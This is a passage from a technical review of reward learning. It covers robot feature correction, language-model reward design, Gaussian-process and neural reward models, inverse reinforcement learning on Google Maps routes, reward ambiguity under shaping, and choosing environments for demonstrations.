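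In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two paths. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards its beliefs about neglected ones, and assumes irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then asks the question whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, usually one about a neglected feature. On average across 20 simulated set-ups, this improved the reward score by 13.0% after five questions, compared with starting from the unedited beliefs. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions.

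A study with 12 people tested the edited beliefs and the naming of the feature separately and together. Each improved the reward after ten questions (p < 0.001), and each helped more when combined with the other. The researchers supplied the correct classification of the features in all conditions. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated the physical demand of answering questions at 3.8, while those in the previous study had rated demonstrating at 31.7. The difference in overall workload was not significant.

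In the simulations with one neglected feature, naming that feature helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse because answers about the laptop alone do not show how to balance it against everything else. One participant was also unsure how much priority to give the named feature.

Both studies assume that the candidate list already contains the right feature. The robot can ask about the laptop because someone gave it a way to measure distance to laptops, but it cannot ask about a lamp that nobody listed. It may also never ask about a listed feature, because a language model first removes features it judges irrelevant. In the demonstration study, the model is prompted to judge what "a typical human" would consider necessary and to count unclear cases as irrelevant. This works for an ordinary bowl, but the robot may never ask about a bowl that is a family heirloom.

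### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person who pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop also lengthens the arm's path, changes its posture and moves it away from anything beside the laptop. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) instead keep the robot's motion fixed and let the person move virtual objects until the motion is acceptable. The robot's speed and posture stay the same, so they cannot explain why the motion became acceptable.

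In one test, a harmless cup sat beside the laptop. Every model trained on motions of the arm learned to avoid the area around both objects. When only the laptop moved in the traces, a model with hand-built measurements of each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned nearly the right feature. Graph neural networks, which learn the relations between objects instead of being given them, learned to avoid too wide an area. The network from the 2021 method could not link the feature to the laptop.

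In another test, the laptop mattered only when the robot carried an open cup. This time the person moved the arm and also gave traces with a closed cup to show that they had no preference in that case. The 2021 network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph networks reduced the error for the closed cup to almost zero.

Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves and did not test the method with other users. They also specified by hand which objects were open, fragile or hot. An edit can show that the laptop matters without showing why, since moving it changes its distance from both the table's edge and the person. Users also cannot show by moving objects that noise matters while a baby is asleep.

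### Features from a spoken correction

A sentence can identify a feature more directly than a motion can. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which changes a robot's feature list after a remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model checks whether the list already covers the remark. If it does not, the model names a new feature and writes the code to compute it. The model then broadens features to fit the remark's apparent purpose, for example from laptops to all electronics, and removes those that seem irrelevant. FLEX learns the weights of the features from demonstrations.

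In the tests, adding features was not always enough. On a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best, an earlier method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a feature was missing but 0.59 when an existing feature was too narrow. FLEX achieved higher rewards than the alternatives across the experiments, which included a simulated arm and a study with people's own corrections and demonstrations on a real robot.

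*Masked IRL* (2025) uses the language model more narrowly, to decide from an instruction which parts of the recorded state matter. In simulation and on a real robot arm, it needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier language-based methods. This helps when the recorded state is complete, but it cannot add something the robot never measured.

FLEX widens the list, so when someone mentions a laptop, it also protects phones and calculators. But these additions reflect what the language model has learned about people in general, so the heirloom bowl gets onto the list only if its owner mentions it. The additions can also be wrong for the owner, who may be worried about unsaved work on the laptop and see no reason for the robot to avoid a calculator.

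### Reward code written by language models

In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write rewards for a realistic racing game. They gave the model a task description and a list of the game's variables, which they had carefully named and commented, and instructed it to write several components and combine them in a weighted sum. The model could derive new features from the variables, but the researchers had already fixed the available measurements and the reward's overall form.

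The system trains a car on each promising reward, and a second model compares videos of the cars. Later rewards have to agree with these comparisons before the system spends time training on them. If there are n comparisons and a reward agrees with P of them, its score is

σ = (2P − n) / n

Agreement with 15 out of 20 gives 0.5, and agreement with half gives zero. After each round, a person comments on the best car and the language model revises the reward. The resulting cars were competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing program with a reward that experts had refined by hand. This is strong evidence that language models can replace much of the work of designing rewards. It is weaker evidence about unknown preferences, because the objective in racing is largely known, the experiments used one car on one track, and one of the researchers gave all the human feedback.

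*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to search for reward code that explains expert behaviour. Its tests include simulated robots. People can inspect the code to see which features it uses, but they will notice a missing feature only if they think of it themselves.

A feature added to the code also needs a working measurement. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which has language models write the state variables as well as the reward, traces failures to broken links between the variables, the reward terms and the conditions for ending a task. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) warns that language models may leave out key elements when several objectives interact. It suggests starting with reaching the destination and adding the other objectives one at a time, but someone must know what those objectives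 are.

### Estimating what the list leaves out

A test cannot reveal that a reward leaves something out if the test leaves it out too. The system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) derives both the reward and the measures of success from the same description. If the description of a driving task does not suggest that late braking frightens passengers, both may ignore it, and a frightening drive could get a perfect score. The simulated tests of FLEX and of the robots that ask questions have a similar limit. The researchers defined the true reward, so these tests do not penalize a learner for missing a feature the researchers did not think of.

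Human judgements of whole drives are a more independent check. *DriveMind* (2025) describes Revolve, which scores language-model rewards for driving against a small set of trajectories annotated by people. If people dislike a drive that earns a high reward, the reward may be missing a feature. A variant of Revolve labels its own trajectories, which saves human effort, but *DriveMind* warns that this can reinforce unintended biases.

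Comparing independent lists of features could give a rough estimate of how many are missing. If one language model proposes 40 relevant features and another proposes 50, 30 of them might appear on both lists. A standard method for estimating animal populations would then put the total at 40 × 50 / 30, or about 67. The two lists together contain 60, so about seven would be missing. This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a feature more likely to be on the other. Models trained on similar text probably violate that assumption by listing the same common features and missing the same rare ones, which would make the estimate too low. For example, two identical lists of 40 would give an estimate of 40, even if both models had missed the same features.

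A better test would have a model write its list before a robot enters people's homes, then count how many of the residents' later complaints the list covered. Researchers could report common and unusual complaints separately to see whether the model had supplied anything beyond the obvious. The test would still miss problems that people didn't notice.

### Noticing the gap and putting it into words

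Feature traces begin with a correction, and FLEX assumes that the person can see how the robot's path differs from the one they want. But a missing feature may cause no visible problem until someone moves the furniture. Even when the problem is visible, its cause can be hard to identify. In the study of requests for demonstrations, people who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified the feature it had learned badly, even though the researchers had told them all four objectives, which people at home would not be told.

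The person then has to convey what is missing. Bobu and colleagues suspect that people would not know how to use feature traces to teach something as abstract as comfort. Words can also fail to identify the missing feature. A passenger frightened by late braking may only say "slow down". If speed is already on the list of features, a language model could classify the list as sufficient, and the car might drive more slowly but still brake too late.

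## Flexible reward models and what they cost

Teaching a robot one feature at a time only works if somebody notices that a feature is missing. A designer could instead start with a reward model flexible enough to represent almost any preference, and fit it to data. If this works, nobody has to know the reward's form in advance, and the argument about unknown forms loses most of its practical importance.

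### What universal approximation promises

The mathematical support for this reply is the universal approximation theorem. Take any continuous reward R on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any margin of error ε. Some neural network N with a single hidden layer of enough units then satisfies

|N(x) − R(x)| < ε for every input x in the region

A large enough neural family is therefore well specified for any continuous reward that depends only on the network's inputs. The theorem does not limit how large the network must be or guarantee that training will find the right one.

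A flexible reward model also cannot make up for missing inputs. Suppose driving fast is worth +1 to a driver on a dry road and −3 on a wet one, and three-quarters of the trips are on dry roads. A network that receives the speed but not the wetness has to give fast driving a single value. Even if the network were trained on the true reward of every fast trip, its best estimate by squared error would be the average, 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 3 = 0. The average squared error would be 3, however large the network. The same problem arises when the reward depends on past events that the state does not record.

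The other gap concerns situations that nobody demonstrated. Some network matches R over the whole region, but the demonstrations usually cover only a small part of it. Many networks assign the same rewards in that part but different rewards elsewhere, and the theorem gives no reason to expect training to find the one that matches R everywhere.

### Gaussian-process rewards

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions, to learn a reward from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. The reward for a trajectory ξ is R(ξ) = f(Ψ(ξ)), where Ψ(ξ) is a short list of features, such as a car's average speed, and f can be almost any smooth function of them.

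Before any data arrive, the model treats the values of f at any set of trajectories as jointly normal with mean zero. A function called the kernel sets how strongly two of these values vary together:

k(Ψ, Ψ′) = exp(−θ‖Ψ − Ψ′‖²)

The value of k is close to 1 when two trajectories have similar features, so learning the reward of one is strong evidence about the other, and it falls toward 0 as their features move apart. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a second term that fixes the reward of one reference trajectory at zero, because choices reveal only differences between rewards.

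Suppose we leave out that second term, the only feature is the distance to a laptop, θ is 0.01 per square centimetre, and the robot knows that the reward at 20 cm is exactly 1.

| Distance | Predicted reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1.00 | 0 |
| 25 cm | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 30 cm | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| 50 cm | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At 50 cm, the Gaussian process's reward estimate is as uncertain as it was before the robot learned anything. A linear reward w × distance would imply that w = 0.05 and predict a reward of 2.5 at 50 cm, with no uncertainty. The Gaussian process better reflects the lack of data there, but it generalises much less.

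The kernel is also an assumption about the reward's form. With θ at 0.001, the prediction at 50 cm would be 0.41 instead of zero. Someone has to choose or estimate θ, and also choose the features, which determine which trajectories count as similar.

Each choice between two trajectories gives at most one bit of information, so Bıyık and colleagues choose the questions carefully. The robot asks the question with the largest value of

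information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | f)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot cannot predict the answer. The second is small when the person would find the question easy, whichever reward they have. Suppose the robot considers two rewards equally likely. If the person would pick path A 95% of the time under one reward and 5% under the other, the question provides 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits on average. If they would be indifferent under both, the robot still can't predict the answer, but the question provides nothing.

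In simulations of a driving task and a throwing task, the Gaussian process learned better than a linear reward model when the true reward was a quadratic function of the features. When the true reward was linear, the linear model learned faster, although the Gaussian process could eventually match it.

Bıyık and colleagues then had ten people teach a real robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave each of eight targets a score from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Each method learned from 15 answers per person.

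| Reward model | Questions | Correct predictions on new choices | Rating of the final shot (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Chosen for information | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process | Random | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear | Chosen for information | 62% | 3.4 |

The Gaussian process with chosen questions did significantly better than both alternatives on both measures. With five test questions per person, the difference in prediction accuracy amounts to 37 correct answers out of 50 versus 31. The task also suited a non-linear model, because a linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the robot's range and cannot peak at a target in the middle. Squared terms would have removed this restriction, but the study did not test them.

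With random questions, the flexible model predicted people's choices no better than the linear one, so its advantage depended on which questions people were asked. It also depended on having only two features, since Gaussian processes need a lot of computation when there are many features. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to design the features.

### Neural rewards

Neural networks can handle many more inputs. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn and colleagues trained a network on the recorded state of a robot, without features designed for the task. Their cost for state x and motor command u is

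c(x, u) = ‖A y(x) + b‖² + w‖u‖²

where y(x) is the output of a network with two hidden layers, and training sets A, b and the network's own weights. The designer fixes w, the weight on effort.

The noisy-rational model requires a sum over all possible trajectories, which is impractical for a robot arm. Finn and colleagues estimate it from M sampled trajectories τⱼ, and minimise

average cost of the demonstrations + log [(1/M) Σ exp(−c(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ)]

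q(τⱼ) is the probability that the sampling procedure produces τⱼ. The first term lowers the cost of what the person did, and the second raises the cost of sampled alternatives, especially those whose current cost is low. The robot then improves its controller under the new cost, runs it to collect new samples, and repeats the process. A trajectory unlike any demonstration or sample has no direct effect on the fit, so its learned cost is largely arbitrary.

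The networks in their simulations had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and the learner received only 20 to 32 demonstrations per task. Finn and colleagues therefore added two penalties. One discourages sudden changes in how fast the cost rises or falls along a trajectory. The other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration, assuming that the person is making progress towards a goal. That assumption fits putting a plate in a rack, but a person who stirs soup or holds a door open makes no such progress. The designer no longer chooses the features but still makes assumptions about the shape of the reward.

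Finn and colleagues tested the method on a real robot with 25 to 30 human demonstrations per task. In one task, the robot had to place a plate gently in a dish rack. A cost function they wrote by hand made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate. The robot succeeded every time with the learned cost function, even when it reused that function for new rack positions.

The second task was pouring almonds from one cup into another. The robot succeeded in 84.7% of attempts when it kept updating the cost function while practising with the cup in its new position. When it learned a new controller from a previously learned cost function, it succeeded in only 34%. A simpler version, in which y(x) was just the state, never succeeded. That failure is good evidence that the simpler cost function was too restrictive for those inputs, though a designer might have made it work by adding a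 feature for tilt near the target cup.

The drop from 84.7% to 34% matters more for the argument about reward forms. Finn and colleagues write that for complex skills their learned costs tend to explain the demonstrations "only locally", and that one can keep the controller and discard the cost. That is reasonable if the goal is only to pour almonds into a cup. But people learn rewards partly to reuse them in new situations, and this cost was often not good enough for that.

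The network's structure determines the cost outside the data. Its hidden units compute max(z, 0), so far enough from the data y(x) continues in straight lines and the squared part of the cost grows quadratically or stays flat. A linear reward also extrapolates without evidence, but a designer can tell from the sign of a weight whether the reward rises or falls with that feature. The Gaussian process's uncertainty grows away from the data, while a single network gives no uncertainty estimate. Finn and colleagues also tried to learn costs directly from camera pixels, but found the problem too underdetermined for this to work.

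### The Google Maps test

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) report what they believe is the largest published comparison of reward forms on real behaviour in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned people's route preferences from about 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. The recorded features include predicted travel time, distance, surface condition, speed limit and road type.

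Barnes and colleagues compared three reward models. The linear model has about 3,900 parameters worldwide, because it learns separate weights for each region. The neural model has 144,000. The sparse model has 360 million, one for every permitted move from one road segment to the next, and a penalty keeps most of them at or near zero. All three models started from a hand-tuned reward based on travel time, with penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

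The table shows results for driving in nine metropolitan areas, with each reward fitted by the maximum-entropy method. The model's best route counts as correct only if it matches the driver's exactly. Overlap is the fraction of road segments in either route that appear in both.

| Reward | Correct routes | Overlap | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.21% | 0.694 | 4.44 |
| Neural | 45.44% | 0.686 | 3.73 |
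| Sparse | 49.22% | 0.709 | 26.75 |
| Neural and sparse | 50.07% | 0.706 | 2.89 |

Replacing the linear reward with a neural one raised accuracy by 0.23 percentage points and slightly reduced the overlap. With 360,000 test trips, a gain of that size has a p-value of about 0.05. The sparse model was 4.01 points more accurate than the linear one, and adding the neural network to the sparse model raised accuracy by another 0.85 points.

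A sparse parameter can represent anything about a place that the listed features miss. Most of the examples Barnes and colleagues show are map errors. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that segment. In Spokane, the map marked a road as drivable although flexible posts block it, and the model learned a large negative correction. In Syracuse, the model learned a correction for a segment that is sometimes closed.

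The results therefore suggest that, for these trips, missing or wrong information about particular roads mattered much more than non-linear combinations of the recorded features. This partly supports the premise that feature lists are incomplete. A correction such as "this gate is always open" records a fact about the road, and a driver who uses the gate may just want a quick trip. Other corrections may reflect scenery, safety or a stressful junction. Barnes and colleagues do not estimate how much of the gain comes from each kind of correction.

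The comparison may also understate the value of non-linearity. With two other probabilistic ways of fitting the reward, the network beat the linear model by 0.93 and 0.74 points, though the sparse gain was still about 3.75 with both. The network was small, with two hidden layers of 18 units. To save memory, Barnes and colleagues also merged road segments and added up their features, which loses nothing for a linear reward but introduces errors for a non-linear one. A larger network with unmerged data might have done better.

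The trips come from people using the app's navigation, so some drivers were probably following its suggestions. On those trips, a model can score well just by matching the app's earlier choices.

The sparse model is close to the table with one entry per state that looked impractical for a kitchen, but it works here because there is so much data. An average driving trip covers about 100 road segments, so 110 million trips would provide roughly 30 observations per parameter, very unevenly spread. Nobody can give a household robot that many demonstrations. The sparse parameters also cannot transfer, because a newly built road has no correction until people have driven on it. Even the other rewards fitted less well when Barnes and colleagues applied them outside the region they were trained on.

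The final worldwide model took 1.4 years of GPU time to train and raised accuracy from 42.83% with the hand-tuned cost function to 49.58%. That gain is probably worth the expense for a service with this many users.

The sparse model is also easier to inspect than the much smaller neural model. Each of its parameters corresponds to a place, so someone can list the largest corrections and look at the roads they apply to. The neural network's individual weights have no such meaning, so a designer who wants to know why it gives a route a low reward has to test how its output changes with the inputs. A reward is interpretable when its parameters refer to things a person can check, and those of flexible models usually don't.

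### Why the sparse model has a poor likelihood

The sparse model predicts more of the drivers' routes correctly than the linear model does, but its negative log-likelihood is six times as large. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which route has the highest reward, while likelihood depends on the probability the model gave to the route the driver took.

Suppose drivers choose between two routes and take the first 80% of the time. A model with a reward difference of ln 4 (about 1.39) between the routes predicts this split exactly, with an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50. Multiplying both rewards by 20 leaves the first route the best, so accuracy stays at 80%. But the model then gives the second route almost no probability, and since one driver in five takes it, the average negative log-likelihood rises to about 5.5.

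An underconfident model can also score badly on a long trip. If it gives the driver's actual move a probability of 77% at each of 100 segments, its score adds up to about 26, even if that move is always the one it rates most likely. So we can't tell from the figure of 26.75 whether the sparse model was too confident or not confident enough.

Barnes and colleagues do not explain the result, but their set-up suggests a reason. The linear and neural models can scale all their rewards up or down by changing a few weights. The sparse model starts from the hand-tuned cost with all its corrections at zero. To change the overall scale, it would have to adjust millions of corrections, which a penalty discourages. It can therefore correct a blocked road but probably not a badly scaled cost. The combined model fits this explanation, because its network can set the scale and it has the best likelihood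 of the four.

The poor likelihood does little harm in a navigation service that only needs the best route. It would matter for a robot that uses the same probabilities to judge whether its reward explains a person's behavior, as in the methods that estimate β. Such a robot could flag a reward that ranks routes well, only because the reward's scale is wrong.

### Two rewards that fit equally well

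A perfectly flexible reward can fit behaviour without containing any knowledge of what the person wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows how. In the step-by-step version of the noisy-rational model with β = 1, a person in state s takes action a with a probability proportional to

exp(r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′)), where V(s) = log Σ exp(r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′))

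V is the value of being in a state, the sum runs over the actions available there, and s′ is the next state. Suppose π(a | s) is the person's actual probability of taking action a in state s, and the reward is r(s, a) = log π(a | s). The terms exp(r) then add up to 1 in every state, so V is zero everywhere. The model predicts π exactly, but its reward only restates the person's behaviour.

Many other rewards fit equally well. For any function c of the state, the reward

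r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + c(s) − γ · average of c(s′)

predicts the same behaviour. This is the potential-based shaping that designers use to help an agent learn without changing its best policy. What makes it safe for them makes it a problem here, because no demonstration in the same environment can reveal c.

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, give a simple case. Someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. A slightly larger example shows why this matters after a change. A robot carrying a cup comes to a junction where the left corridor leads to a table and the right one to a sink. A person guides it left nine times in ten. Two possible rewards are

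- 2.2 for having the cup at the table, and nothing for either turn
- log 0.9 for turning left and log 0.1 for turning right, and nothing for where the cup ends up

Both rewards predict a left turn 90% of the time, because the two options differ by ln 9, or about 2.2, under each. Each reward is also a shaped version of the other. Builders then rearrange the corridors so that the left one leads to the sink and the right one to the table.

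| Reward | Predicted left turns before | Predicted left turns after |
|---|---|---|
| For the table | 90% | 10% |
| For the turn | 90% | 90% |

More demonstrations in the old building, however many, would not help to choose between the two rewards. A linear reward with a single feature, "cup at the table", would lead to the right answer because it cannot express the second reward. If the person preferred the left corridor because it is quieter, the same restriction would lead to the wrong answer. A flexible model avoids ruling out the true reward, but it also leaves more wrong rewards that fit the demonstrations.

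The ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that rewards related by shaping give the same difference in value between any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor do not change. A designer who only wants to compare policies in the old building needs only log π.

For other uses, the paper proposes a normalisation, an extra condition that leaves only one reward. For example, the designer might fix the reward of a reference action, such as doing nothing, in every state. But the designer still has to choose the right condition. In the corridor example, suppose the designer sets the rewards for turning right and for ending at the table or the sink to zero. The only remaining reward gives 2.2 for turning left, and it fails after the rebuilding. To get the right answer,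 the designer would have to know in advance what the table is worth, which the learner was supposed to find out.

Shehab and colleagues use weaker assumptions about structure. They let the reward change over time and look for the version that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes. Alternatively, they look for a reward that uses as few features as possible, without naming those features beforehand:

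r_t = U α_t

The learner has to find both the feature matrix U and the weights α_t at each time t. This comes closer than most methods to learning a reward's form from behaviour. But it relies on the assumption that the person's true reward has few features, which may not hold.

### Watching the expert in several environments

Another way to choose between the corridor rewards is to ask the person to guide the robot again after the rebuilding. If the learner has a feature for turning left, with weight w₁, and one for reaching the table, with weight w₂, the log-odds of a left turn are w₁ + w₂ in the old building and w₁ − w₂ in the new one. If the person turns left 90% of the time in the old building and 10% in the new one, then w₁ + w₂ = 2.2 and w₁ − w₂ = −2.2, so w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2.2.

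*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies which environments to use when demonstrations are expensive. For each environment, the method measures how strongly a change in each combination of weights would affect the expert's behaviour. In the old building, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount has no effect, so demonstrations there provide no information about that combination. The method first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then selects environments where a demonstration should give the most information about the combinations that are still most uncertain.

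With high probability, the loss from using the learned reward in an environment P is then at most of the order of

d* · d_U / N + g(P) · B²

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of demonstrated trajectories, d_U counts the independent combinations of weights that the training environments can reveal, and d* is a related measure of dimension. B is a limit on the size of the weights. The first term shrinks as N grows. The second does not, because g(P) measures how much behaviour in P depends on combinations that no training environment reveals. A learner that only ever sees the old building keeps this second error in the new one.

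Villin and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner received 100 demonstrations from up to ten training environments. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100, for different amounts of variation among the training environments.

| Method | Worst loss |
|---|---|
| Chosen environments, without the first cycle | 12.63 |
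| Chosen environments, after the first cycle | 13.63 |
| All environments in turn | 19.59 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 20.01 |
| Reward learned from one environment | 24.36 |

The reward learned from one environment transferred worse than copying the expert's actions. Abbeel and Ng had argued for learning rewards because agents need to act in situations the expert never met, but this result shows that a learned reward does not guarantee they can do so well. The features here only labelled states and actions, so the reward had little structure to help it generalise.

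In another test with 100 mazes, choosing which maze to demonstrate next gave the same result after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn gave after 100. The method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. These mazes were useful because an expert who wanders at random when no goal is reachable reveals that the ordinary squares are all worth the same.

These results rest on strong assumptions: the true reward is linear in features the learner already knows, the environments are small enough to list every state, and the expert follows the noisy-rational model with a known reliability. Villin and colleagues extend the theory to experts who deviate from that model, with an extra error that grows with the deviation. They also suggest learning the features with a neural network, but leave this to future work.

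So the method narrows down the rewards within a known form, but it does not find the form. The designer also has to supply environments that differ in the right ways. If every kitchen used for training has a low-hanging lamp, the method cannot determine what the person would do without it. Varying the environment distinguishes between rewards only if the learner has some model of how the person plans, because behaviour alone cannot be used to tell what the person wants from what they do by mistake.

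### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models use flexible rewards on a very large scale. They ask people which of two answers to the same question they prefer, then train a neural network to give each answer a score r so that P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))). Nobody has to list the features of a good answer, but the network can only use what is in the text, and if the preferred answers tend to be longer, a reward for length may fit the choices well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for rewards fitted to rankings of imperfect demonstrators with the same kind of formula. It constructs datasets with enough information to identify rewards under which the best behaviour is almost optimal, yet every reward the ranking method can return rates that behaviour as worse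 than some alternative by at least a fixed amount. The proof doesn't establish how often such failures occur in the reward models that developers use. Kim and colleagues' own method avoids the failure in these cases, and they report that it beat their baselines in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model. But someone has to tell the method the most that each demonstrator could fall short of the best behaviour.
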